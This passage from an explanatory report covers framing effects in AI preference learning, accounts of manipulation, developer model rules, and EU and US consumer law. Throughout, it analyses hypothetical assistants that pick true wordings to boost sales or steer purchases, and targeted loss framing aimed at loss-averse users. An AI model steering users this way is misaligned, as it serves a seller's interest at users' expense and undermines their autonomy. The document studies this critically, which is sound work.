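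A better statistical model could allow for unreliable raters, which would help with random errors. It can't correct an effect of wording if all the raters saw the same wording, because the data then contain no other wording to compare it with.

### Changing the question to fit the learner

Another approach is to change the questions so that people's answers fit the model the learner already assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a simple driving game. A vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Participants compared short stretches of driving. One model assumes that they prefer the stretch that earned more points, and another that they prefer the one with better decisions. A driver who collects coins while moving away from the goal may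 earn more points despite making worse decisions.

With nine people in each group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers slightly toward the first model. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" had no clear effect. In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to move answers toward a third model significantly moved them toward the decision-based model instead. Training people to apply a model had stronger effects, but training in the decision-based model did not carry over to a new game.

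Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught everyone the scoring rules, so they could check what the system learned against the right answer. There is no right answer to check against when a system learns how a user feels about losing $100. A learner that assumes W could ask all its questions in terms of current wealth and get answers that fit its model, but those answers wouldn't show that W is the user's normative frame.

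They also suggest asking about the same events in more than one way. Winning a lottery is better than losing it, but buying the ticket may still have been a bad decision. An assistant could ask a user who won the $110/$100 bet whether she is happy with the result, and separately whether she thinks taking the bet was a good decision.

### The reference point in Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

One popular training method takes its name and part of its mathematics from prospect theory. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*, learns from answers labeled desirable or undesirable, such as those with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and doesn't need people to compare pairs. For each answer it calculates

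r = log(probability under the new model / probability under the original model).

The value of the answer is then

λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) if it is desirable, and λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is undesirable.

Here σ is the same S-shaped function that RLHF uses to turn a difference in rewards into a probability, β controls how quickly the value levels off, and z₀ is the reference point. If training doubles the probability of an answer, r is 0.69. If z₀ is 0.2, that answer is 0.49 above the reference point.

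z₀ is meant to measure how far the new model has moved from the original, averaged over the new model's answers. The program estimates it by pairing each prompt in a batch with an answer to a different prompt, averaging r over these mismatched pairs, and using zero if the average is negative. Neither the quantity nor the estimate measures what a user expected or considers neutral.

The method doesn't assume loss aversion either. Its weights for desirable and undesirable answers, λ_D and λ_U, both equal 1 by default. After adjusting for the number of examples of each kind, Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving desirable answers between 1 and 1.5 times as much weight as undesirable ones. They suggest the reverse for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

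On a test of school mathematics, KTO beat direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that learns from pairs, by 13.5 percentage points, and removing z₀ lowered KTO's score by 4 points. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) extends KTO to another type of language model, and *SLIME* (2026) still describes the reference point as an estimate from mismatched answers. KTO's success shows that the formula helps to train models, but not that it describes how users judge answers.

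Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove a result which implies that comparisons can't show which answers people see as gains and which as losses. Suppose the true reward of every possible answer to one question rose by 5. People would still prefer the same answers to the same degree, but more of the answers might be above the reference point.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down could show this, but it also depends on what the user expected. If an assistant promises a brilliant answer and gives a decent one, the user may mark it undesirable. KTO would count her disappointment against the answer, because its reference point, z₀, doesn't include the promise.

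### Learning a user's attitude to risk

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two people, Nate and Kate, who are choosing where to eat. Both like restaurant A more than twice as much as restaurant B, and both know they have a 50% chance of getting a table at A and are certain to get one at B. Nate tries A and Kate goes to B. An AI that booked tables for them would need to know their attitudes to risk as well as their tastes.

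Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways of designing such an AI. A "proxy agent" copies the user's attitude to risk. An "off-the-shelf tool" has an attitude that its developer sets or tightly limits, which could protect people from their own recklessness. They consider training a proxy by having it imitate the user's choices, follow her instructions or learn from her stated preferences. But they argue that hypothetical choices don't predict real ones and that different ways of measuring risk attitudes give inconsistent results. They propose starting with a general way to classify users' attitudes that doesn't involve learning.

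If Kate chose B after her assistant stressed the 50% chance of being turned away from A, a proxy that learned from her choice could treat her reaction to that wording as her attitude to risk and apply it to her investments. An off-the-shelf tool avoids this mistake, but its developer may choose an attitude that suits neither Kate nor Nate. Asking Kate about several realistic choices, worded in different ways, would at least show how much her apparent attitude depends on the wording.

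### Governing changes in preference

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences, so developers should limit how they do it. In their model, a person's preferences and beliefs change along with the outside world. The model also separates what an AI does from how it presents information, frames options and asks questions. They propose five constraints, which the table applies to an assistant that persuades a user to take the $110/$100 bet by describing the $100 as already spent.

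| Constraint | Would it stop the assistant? |
|---|---|
| Don't create conflict between a person's wants, goals and values | Only if the bet conflicts with something like a savings goal |
| Don't cause results that the person rejects on looking back | Only if she later regrets the bet |
| Limit how far and how fast preferences change | Possibly, if a shift in her reference point counts |
| Don't increase factual errors | No, if she knows that declining keeps the $100 |
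| Keep the person's options open when her preferences are unclear | Probably not, because little is at stake |

The rule against factual errors doesn't cover equivalence framing, since both descriptions are true. The rule about looking back has the same weakness as Carroll and colleagues' second objective, because an assistant could also influence how she remembers the bet.

The remaining constraint, a limit on how much preferences change, is the most useful one for framing. Kanwal and Tran would measure the change against a baseline, such as what would happen with minimal intervention or, in education, with a human tutor. They leave open how to measure preferences, how much change to allow and which baseline to use. They also assume that designers control the presentation while the AI chooses its actions, but a chatbot does both when it writes a sentence. To apply the limit to the bet, a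 developer would first have to decide which description of the bet to use as the baseline.

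## When is choosing a frame manipulation?

An assistant describing the risk of an operation to a patient has to give the survival rate, the death rate, or both in some order. All of these descriptions are true, but the patient reads only one, so she can't tell whether another would have changed her mind or why the assistant chose the one she got.

Three imaginary assistants show where accounts of manipulation disagree. A shop's assistant can truthfully write that nine in ten buyers keep a pair of headphones or that one in ten returns them, and it writes whichever sells more. An insurance assistant earns nothing from sales but thinks a user should pay $55 to avoid an even chance of a $100 repair bill. To get her to buy, it emphasizes the $100 and calls the premium an ordinary household expense. A medical assistant always gives survival rates instead of death rates, only because most of its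 training text did.

The insurance assistant's wording works well if Kőszegi and Rabin are right that people buy such insurance when they already expect to pay for it. Describing both the premium and the bill as losses could discourage the customer from buying, since people tend to gamble when every option is a loss.

### Three accounts of manipulation

The most influential account treats manipulation as hidden influence. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they make them. Their longer article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), discusses cases including advertisements aimed at vulnerable teenagers and software that nudges workers. They accept that manipulation can cost people money but consider the damage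 to autonomy more serious, because the decision is no longer fully the person's own.

On this account, the shop's assistant manipulates customers who don't realize that it picked the sentence for its effect on them. The insurance assistant also manipulates its user, because good intentions don't prevent the damage to her autonomy. The medical assistant doesn't manipulate anyone, since it isn't exploiting anything.

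It is harder to say what has to be hidden. The user can see the words but may not know about the alternative wording, the effect of the chosen wording on her, or the purpose behind that choice. If an unnoticed effect is enough, almost all framing is covert, because people don't usually realize that a different description might have changed their preference. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of how to warn users about manipulation, uses a stricter definition, in which an AI covertly steers the user toward a hidden objective. The shop's assistant might not meet this definition, because everyone knows that a shop wants to sell headphones. The insurance assistant would meet it because it looks like a neutral adviser, even though it is better intentioned.

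The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more concerned with reflection than with secrecy. In his view, an effort to influence someone is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage her capacity to reflect and deliberate, so manipulation can be a matter of degree. The insurance assistant gives the user much less to weigh if it writes only about the $100 than if it adds that going without insurance costs $50 on average, $5 less than the premium.

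But frames might not bypass reflection. A user who counts the $100 in the $110/$100 bet as already spent can think hard about the bet and do the arithmetic correctly. The frame only changes where her reasoning starts. Research on query theory also suggests that frames work partly by changing the order in which people think of considerations. An account on which influence is wrong only if it bypasses reflection could therefore miss a good deal of framing.

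*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), an earlier paper by Carroll and other colleagues, deals with systems whose motives are harder to describe than a person's. It sets out four criteria:

- Incentives: the system can get more reward by changing what the user does or believes. For example, a recommender system may benefit from making its users more predictable.
- Intent: the system acts as though it were planning how its behavior will affect some objective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) explains that this doesn't require humanlike thought, and that it separates a systematic pattern from an accident.
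- Covertness: the user is unaware of the influence.
- Harm: the influence leaves the user worse off.

The table applies all three accounts to the imaginary assistants.

| Account | Shop's assistant | Insurance assistant | Medical assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulative if customers don't know why it chose the wording | Manipulative despite its good intentions | Not manipulative |
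| Too little reflection | Partly, since few customers will work out the return rate | Depends on what else it tells her | Not manipulative, since it makes no effort to influence |
| Four criteria | Incentive and intent are clear, and harm depends on the headphones | Intent is clear, but incentive and harm are doubtful | Covert, but without intent |

Of these criteria, intent is the most useful for framing because a developer can test for it. If the shop starts earning more from another brand and the assistant's favorable wording moves to that brand, the wording serves the shop's income. Salvi and colleagues' book experiment was a test of this kind. They chose the sponsored books at random, so their quality can't explain why the chatbots praised them so lavishly.

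The medical assistant is harder to judge than the table suggests. If its developer trained it on ratings from patients who liked hearing good news, the training rewarded the habit even though nobody planned it. Some philosophers also argue that manipulation can be open, and define it as careless influence. On that view, the developer can't excuse the habit as an accident if it knows the habit affects patients' choices but doesn't care whether it helps them decide.

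### Is framing acceptable because it is unavoidable?

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler have long defended "nudges", such as automatic enrollment in a pension, partly by arguing that people always choose in a setting that influences them. The same argument applies to assistants. If every description of an operation influences the patient, an assistant isn't at fault merely because its description does.

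A reason for choosing a description can be unacceptable even when some description has to be chosen. An employer has to interview one of the candidates first, but arranging the order to favor a friend is still unfair. Similarly, the shop's assistant has to describe the return rate somehow, but we can still object that it chose the description based on sales.

Martino Banchio, an economist at Bocconi University, makes a similar point about the questions assistants ask. An assistant helping a user find a restaurant may first ask whether she prefers meat or fish, which narrows the options before she has seen any. Banchio has no objection if the assistant is looking for the restaurant she would like best. But if restaurants pay to appear, the same kind of question can lead her to the one that paid most. Her final say limits the assistant's power but doesn't remove it.

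The argument also excuses less than it seems to. An assistant describing the $110/$100 bet has to state the amounts in some way, but it doesn't have to suggest that the user think of the $100 as already spent, compare wordings by how many sales they produce, or record which ones persuade her.

If an assistant chose between equivalent wordings at random, nobody's interests would determine the choice, but the wording each user got could still influence her. Randomness can also make steering more effective. Banchio compares a predictable assistant to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first, persuading some customers while others ignore him. Banchio argues that because an assistant doesn't know a user's tastes, varying the order of its questions and recommendations gives it some influence over everyone.

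The insurance assistant would have to know what helps the user to justify its frame on the grounds that some frame is inevitable and this one helps her. The insurance costs $5 more than the average bill, so it makes sense only if an unexpected $100 expense would cause her trouble. If the assistant knows she couldn't pay, it can tell her that this is why she should buy. It would need a persuasive frame mainly if it expected her to reject that reason, and then it would be overruling her.

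### What personalization adds

When a company uses one wording for everybody, it influences some people and not others. Personalization lets it give each person the wording most likely to work on her. Personalized wording is much closer to what Susser and colleagues mean by targeting and exploiting a weakness. It is also harder to discover. A journalist can criticize a banner every visitor sees, but if each visitor sees a different one, only the company knows the pattern.

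An assistant could also use the same knowledge to protect people. If it knew that a user reacted strongly to talk of losses, it could avoid such talk or show her both wordings. A company with something to sell has less reason to do this.

*Treatment Targeting by Scaled Behavioral Measurement* (Bauer, Grunewald and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of targeted framing at a German online fashion retailer. In autumn 2020, nearly 500,000 visitors each saw one of two randomly assigned banners for the same discount. One read "Secure your discount of up to 70% on items on sale", and the other began "Don't lose your discount" instead.

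On average, the loss wording made no clear difference. Spending rose by 0.06% in the paper's regression, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7% to 2.8%. (The text gives the increase as 0.63%, which doesn't fit that interval.)

Bauer and colleagues then tested whether the effect depended on loss aversion. They gave 582 visitors a 15% discount voucher, which each person could keep or stake on a gamble. The gamble gave an even chance of a 5% voucher or a better one, worth 20%, 25% or 30% depending on the version. They counted people who refused as more loss-averse, especially if they refused one of the better gambles. The loss wording raised spending by roughly 28% among those who refused and lowered it by roughly 38% among those who gambled. Both figures are imprecise because the sample was small.

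Next, they trained a model to predict a visitor's category from 33 features that websites record by default, such as device, browser, region and the page the visitor came from. They applied the model to the other visitors, who had never taken the voucher test.

| Visitors | Effect of the loss wording on spending |
|---|---|
| Predicted to be more loss-averse (43%) | +4.0% |
| Predicted to be less loss-averse (57%) | −2.9% |

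Bauer and colleagues estimate that showing the loss wording only to the first of these groups would have raised revenue by 1.6%. This estimate comes from the randomized data, and the retailer never ran the targeted version. A standard method that learned directly from visitors' reactions to the two banners would have raised revenue by only about 0.2%. Measuring a psychological trait in a few hundred people was apparently more useful than a large amount of sales data, so this kind of targeting is cheap.

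The overall gain of 1.6% is less certain than the paper's 95% interval of 1.4% to 1.8% implies. That interval describes the average of 100 simulations that each used half of the same data, so running more simulations would narrow it without adding evidence. All of the gain comes from the people who would see the loss wording, and the 4.0% effect on them has a p-value of about 0.08. That implies an interval for the overall gain from just below zero to about 3.5%. The evidence that the two groups reacted differently is stronger, with a p-value below 0.02.

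It is also unclear how much loss aversion contributed to the effect. The least generous gamble offered an even chance of gaining 5 points of discount or losing 10. If value is linear, anyone with λ above 0.5 would refuse it, including people who weigh gains and losses equally. The visitors whom the model labeled as more loss-averse also spent about 15% more under the ordinary wording, so the model may have detected some other difference between shoppers. "Don't lose" could also suggest that the offer is about to end, in which case the wording would give information about the discount as well as framing it.

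If the retailer used this targeting, its incentive and intent would be clear, and no customer could see that others got a different banner. Harm is harder to establish, because the discount was real and the study measured what people spent, not whether they were glad they spent it. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that opaque targeting can exploit less sophisticated customers, and argue that targeting by a known trait is at least easy to explain. But the shop would be telling a customer that it chose her banner because it predicted she strongly dislikes losses, and few customers would find that reassuring.

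An assistant could learn much more about a user than her browser and region, but more data doesn't guarantee better targeting. In Pilli and Nallur's experiment, chat transcripts hardly helped GPT-4.1 predict people's choices.

### What developers tell their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, prohibits them from pursuing an agenda of their own by steering users (OpenAI, 2025). It lists selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as forms of steering. A related rule on objectivity gives the example of a user who asks whether to adopt a dog or go to a breeder, and marks an answer that argues only for adoption as a violation.

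These rules cover emphasis framing well. They are less clear about equivalence framing, because an assistant that gives only the survival rate hasn't hidden anything the patient couldn't work out. They also don't settle the case of the shop's assistant, which is pursuing the shop's agenda rather than its own. Companies that build on OpenAI's models can change the default of objectivity, but they can't use the models for manipulation, which OpenAI treats as a red line in every deployment. Whether the headphone sentence crosses that line depends on which account of manipulation one accepts.

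OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, and the current version dates from October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, and organizes the guidance around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency require a model to be truthful about its knowledge, actions and doubts. Either wording of a death rate could meet that standard. Another value, human agency, is more relevant to framing because it means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

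Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the red lines are unchanged and quotes a new passage. It says that a model may raise consequences a user has overlooked and help her reflect, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as her decision. The insurance assistant could therefore ask its user whether she could afford the $100, but choosing its words to secure the purchase would go too far. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. Choosing between two true wordings is a difficult case.

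*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic's models should not deliberately create false impressions, including through technically true statements or selective framings. The models also shouldn't influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses, and should appeal to emotion or self-interest only when this is accurate and relevant. They may still choose what to emphasize, and may frame bad news compassionately, as long as they don't mislead anyone.

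"Nine in ten buyers keep it" gives no false impression of the return rate, so only the rule about psychological weaknesses would stop the shop's assistant from saying it. Askell and colleagues add a useful test: if a model wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. The shop's assistant would hardly want to tell customers that it chose the sentence because it sells more headphones. The test does little about the medical assistant, which has no plan that it could disclose.

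Models don't always follow published rules. When OpenAI tested its models against its Model Spec, the later GPT-5 models had compliance scores in the mid-to-high 80s. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 rules and found inconsistencies of up to 20%. It used other models to judge the answers, and a judge that reads one true answer may not detect a problem with its wording. To catch the shop's assistant, a tester would have to compare its answers when different products are profitable. Catching targeted framing would require comparing the answers that different users receive.

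### Does disclosing a frame remove its effect?

Some of the things a company can disclose help more than others, and disclosing an interest seems to do little. It didn't make people noticeably more resistant to the bank's chatbot in Greubel and colleagues' study. In Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, a warning and labels helped people name the promoted books but made no clear difference to how many chose one.

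People can notice an influence and still follow it. A test of disclosure therefore has to measure what people believe or choose as well as what they notice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tests an interface that discloses a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation, and measures how much users' beliefs shift. The paper builds on work by Shen and colleagues, who found that chatbots with hidden incentives can change people's beliefs in everyday conversations about advice.

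Both the labels and the bank's name showed people who might profit. An assistant that disclosed a frame would have to say something different, such as "I described this as a loss, and people often choose differently when I describe it as a gain." The user would then know that her reaction might depend on the wording, but not how she would have reacted to the other wording. Showing her both would tell her more, but she might still be torn between them, and whichever came first could have an advantage.

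Disclosure also creates a problem for the view that manipulation is hidden influence. If secrecy were the only objection to promoting sponsored products, a shop could answer it by labeling them, even if customers went on buying them almost as often. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts that covertness is a good sign of manipulation on average but warns that relying on it can backfire.

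## Which laws limit manipulative framing?

Neither the European Union nor the United States bans framing as such. A company can break consumer law with true statements if it presents them in a misleading way. Most of the practices lawmakers call dark patterns are interface tricks, such as fake notifications or a cancel button that is hard to find. It is much less clear when a company breaks the law by choosing one true wording over another.

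Suppose an online shop sells a $55 repair plan for an appliance that has an even chance of needing a $100 repair. Its chatbot states the price and says, "You have a 50% chance of losing $100," without mentioning that the customer has the same chance of paying nothing. The shop chose this sentence because it sold the most plans in a test. In one version of the case, the shop shows the sentence to every customer, and in another, only to those a model predicts are loss-averse.

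### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The technique must aim to materially distort someone's behavior, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

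In February 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on the ban. They don't bind the courts, but they explain how the Commission interprets each condition. The ban applies only if all the conditions are met at once, with a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm. Because the fines are high, the Commission wants regulators to interpret the ban narrowly.

Most of the guidelines' examples of subliminal techniques are things people can't consciously perceive, such as images that flash past too quickly. But the Commission also counts influence when a person doesn't notice how it works or what effect it has, which could describe a great deal of framing. One of its examples, "misdirection", draws attention to some content so that people overlook the rest, much like emphasis framing. Still, the Act refers to techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", which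 fits a flashed image better than a sentence the customer has read.

The shop's sentence better fits the category of purposefully manipulative techniques. The Commission defines these as techniques that are designed to influence people, or objectively aim to, in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting cognitive biases or psychological vulnerabilities. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. A system may learn manipulative behavior from its training data or from human feedback that rewarded it. The ban doesn't cover incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions against significant harm.

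Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information. The shop's sentence isn't false, so a regulator would have to show that it misleads customers about the risk.

The Commission reads "material distortion" as a substantial loss of the ability to decide. It also says that an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's behavior. Few users know how an assistant's wording affects them, so a literal reading would make many decisions that people reach with an assistant uninformed. But a regulator would still have to prove that the wording substantially impaired those decisions.

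Significant harm is the hardest condition for a case about framing to meet. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should consider how severe, lasting and widespread it is. But the effect on each individual must also be significant. The repair plan costs customers $5 more on average than it saves them, so the harm would be too small to meet this condition even if a million people bought the plan.

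The harm condition also permits some hidden influence that many philosophers would call manipulative. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The ban doesn't apply, because any discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it.

A medical AI assistant is more likely than a shop's to cause significant harm. If it described an operation only by its death rate and a patient refused the surgery she needed, the harm could be severe. A regulator would still have to show that the wording was more than an accidental pattern and that it substantially impaired her decision.

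### Where ordinary persuasion ends

The Commission tries to separate manipulation from lawful persuasion. Persuasion is open about its aims, gives relevant and accurate information, and lets people judge that information for themselves. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Manipulation is usually covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense.

Advertising is not manipulative in itself, even when AI personalizes it. A system that openly recommends products using preferences the user can control is persuading, but it would be manipulating a shopper if it secretly inferred her emotions and offered her more expensive products when she was most likely to buy. Consent can also matter, so a language course may use subliminal techniques if learners know about them and freely agree.

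The shop's sentence has features of both. It is accurate and mentions a real risk that a sensible customer would want to consider. But the shop hasn't told her why it chose those words, and the Commission expects a persuasive system to explain its objectives. Few advertisements would meet that standard. Failing it doesn't make a practice illegal, though, because the practice would still have to meet every condition of the ban.

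### The AI Act in December 2026

The ban on manipulation has applied since February 2, 2025, as Inside Privacy notes. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which did not suspend the ban. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus moved the deadlines for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, added new prohibitions and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The new prohibitions, which concern sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, took effect on December 2, 2026.

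National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Both the developer of a model and the shop that uses it can be responsible. The Commission expects developers of general-purpose systems to build in safeguards against manipulation they can reasonably foresee, and businesses not to bypass those safeguards.

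### When true information is misleading

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) is a more likely basis for a case against the shop. It covers sales to consumers in every sector and doesn't require significant harm. Under Article 6, factually correct information can still be misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer and lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, so a regulator doesn't have to find customers who actually changed their minds.

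The directive's blacklist of practices that are always unfair bans shops from presenting rights that consumers already have by law as a special feature of their own offer. Such a statement may be accurate, but it misleads by suggesting that other shops don't give the same rights. The blacklist also bans materially inaccurate claims that exaggerate the danger to a customer's personal safety if she doesn't buy, which covers some appeals to loss.

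If the chatbot describing the repair plan mentioned the $100 bill but not its probability, a regulator could argue that it had left out information customers need, which the directive treats as a misleading omission. Once the chatbot gives the 50% figure, customers can work out the probability of the other outcome themselves. Emphasis framing that hides an important fact is therefore easier to challenge than equivalence framing.

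A regulator could also use the directive's general clause, which bans practices that fall short of professional diligence and materially distort consumers' behavior. It could argue that an honest trader wouldn't choose a description to exploit a bias, even if the description misled nobody. The shop would reply that choosing effective words is ordinary advertising.

In its 2024 *Compass Banca* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair the decisions of even the directive's average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. That standard therefore does not necessarily exclude people who are swayed by a frame. The case concerned an Italian lender that offered loans together with unrelated insurance. The court did not hold that presenting the two products together was unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator still has to show what was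 wrong with a particular presentation.

### The Digital Services Act and its gaps

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts their ability to make free and informed decisions. As a ban on manipulative framing, it has two large gaps.

Article 25 covers only online platforms, which are services such as marketplaces and social networks that publish content for their users. A shop selling its own products is not a platform, and an assistant that answers one person in private doesn't easily fit the definition. Article 25 also excludes practices that the UCPD or the EU's data protection law already covers. Most attempts to sell to consumers fall under the UCPD, so this exclusion removes many cases people would expect the article to address.

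Lawyers also complain that EU laws use different words for similar things. The law firm Goodwin (2025) lists "coerce", "deceive", "manipulate", "subvert" and "materially distort" among the terms for dark patterns, and warns that several regulators could pursue a company over the same design. The greater danger for consumers may be that no law protects them, because each one excludes cases that another is supposed to cover.

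### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, which would close part of this gap. It would repeal the UCPD and move its main rules into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would also add new rules for digital services. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and either could change the text.

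Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behavior. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that the ban is worded like Article 25 of the DSA but would apply to every trader with an online interface. The shop would therefore have to comply, though it could argue that a sentence in a chat is content rather than part of an interface. The article's wording leaves room for that argument, but the argument looks weak because a chatbot's answers are most of what its interface offers.

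The proposal would also blacklist ten deceptive designs, making them illegal in all circumstances. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists among them fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. None of these involves choosing between two true descriptions, so a regulator would have to challenge the repair plan under the general ban.

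The Commission could later extend the blacklist through delegated acts, which are legal measures it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the Council. It might, for example, add the targeting of loss frames at people likely to respond to them. *The Digital Fairness Act* predicts a dispute over whether new prohibitions are too important for the Commission to add this way. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the power and want it to cover the whole blacklist, including practices outside digital services.

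Commentators disagree more sharply about the new test for vulnerable consumers. The UCPD gives extra protection to people who are vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". The proposal refers to disability, age and credulity, and adds any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment. Sibony and colleagues see this as recognizing that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that being vulnerable would no longer be enough to qualify for extra protection. Online, people are often vulnerable because they are tired, lonely or short of money, and companies can detect this from their behavior.

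The proposal covers more kinds of circumstances but sets a high threshold. A customer who is exhausted after a night shift may be easier to influence without having suffered anything grave. Ordinary loss aversion is even further from meeting the threshold, since it is neither a misfortune nor unusual.

Breaking any of the new digital rules would automatically count as an unfair practice. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for infringements that are widespread across the EU. National authorities would handle other cases. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

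### Frames aimed at AI agents

The Digital Fairness Act would also include rules on AI agents that act for consumers. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks these rules need a separate analysis, and Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal would protect people well when they use agents.

The law is harder to apply when a seller aims a frame at the agent and the customer never reads it. In Buecheler and colleagues' experiment, for example, keep-rate wording made GPT-4o accept a higher price for headphones. Article 10 would protect consumers from manipulation, so a regulator would have to argue that influencing the agent also distorts its owner's economic behavior. That argument seems reasonable if the owner lets the agent buy for her, because its decision then replaces hers. It is less clear whether the law should compare the agent with an average consumer, who might have ignored the wording,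 or with other agents.

The agent's developer could be responsible too. If a shop pays the developer to favor its products, the case resembles hidden advertising. If the agent is bad at comparing two descriptions of a return rate, the product may be faulty without anyone having manipulated its owner.

### Deception and unfairness in the United States

The United States has no general federal law against manipulation by AI. The main consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices.

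Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they do. The FTC looks at the overall impression, so a literally true statement can be deceptive. If a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. But this standard doesn't cover framing that influences people without misleading them. For example, a customer who knows she has a 50% chance of a $100 repair bill has no false belief about the repair, even if the word "losing" makes her more anxious about it.

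A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury. It doesn't have to create a false belief. The FTC accepts that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, so American law could reach further than the AI Act, because many $5 losses might add up to a substantial injury. It would be harder to show that customers couldn't reasonably have avoided the loss, since the shop would say that they saw the price and the odds and could have declined.

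In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle an FTC case over how it enrolled people in Prime and made it difficult to cancel. It also had to stop using a button that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping," which described declining Prime as a loss. The settlement shows that the FTC will object to such wording, but the case also involved enrollment without proper consent, and no court ruled that the wording alone was illegal.

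Several states define dark patterns in their privacy laws. California and Colorado both describe a dark pattern as a user interface with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing users' autonomy, decision-making or choice. This definition is broad enough to include some framing, and it doesn't require proof of bad intentions. The main consequence is that consent obtained through a dark pattern doesn't count. These laws would therefore matter if a chatbot presented refusing data collection as a loss, but they generally don't ban presenting the refusal of a repair plan that way. States also have laws against unfair and deceptive practices, and many of these laws allow consumers to sue.

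### The repair plan under each law

The table applies these rules to the shop. The results are predictions, since none of the laws has a specific rule for equivalent descriptions.

| Law | Everyone reads the loss frame | Only people predicted to be loss-averse read it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Almost certainly legal, because the harm is too small | Closer to manipulation, but the harm is still too small |
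| DSA, Article 25 | Doesn't apply, because the shop isn't a platform | Doesn't apply |
| UCPD | A case is possible but difficult | Stronger, if the regulator can judge the effect on the targeted group |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposal) | Article 10 might apply | Article 10 might apply, with better evidence of manipulation |
| FTC deception | Unlikely, because the customer isn't misled | Unlikely for the same reason |
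| FTC unfairness | Possible if many people lose money, but they could have declined | Slightly stronger, because customers can't see the targeting |

Targeting is hard to describe as a general attempt to inform customers, so it makes the shop look worse under nearly every law. The AI Act guidelines cite personalized messages that exploit individual vulnerabilities as an example of a manipulative technique. They also allow a regulator to consider the effect on specific individuals when manipulation is highly tailored.

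A separate ban in Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Loss aversion isn't one of the listed vulnerabilities. The Commission also excludes targeting based on general characteristics, such as a person's phone model or city size, when these don't closely track a vulnerable group. The retailer studied by Bauer and colleagues would probably benefit from this exclusion, since the model they built used features such as device, browser and region.

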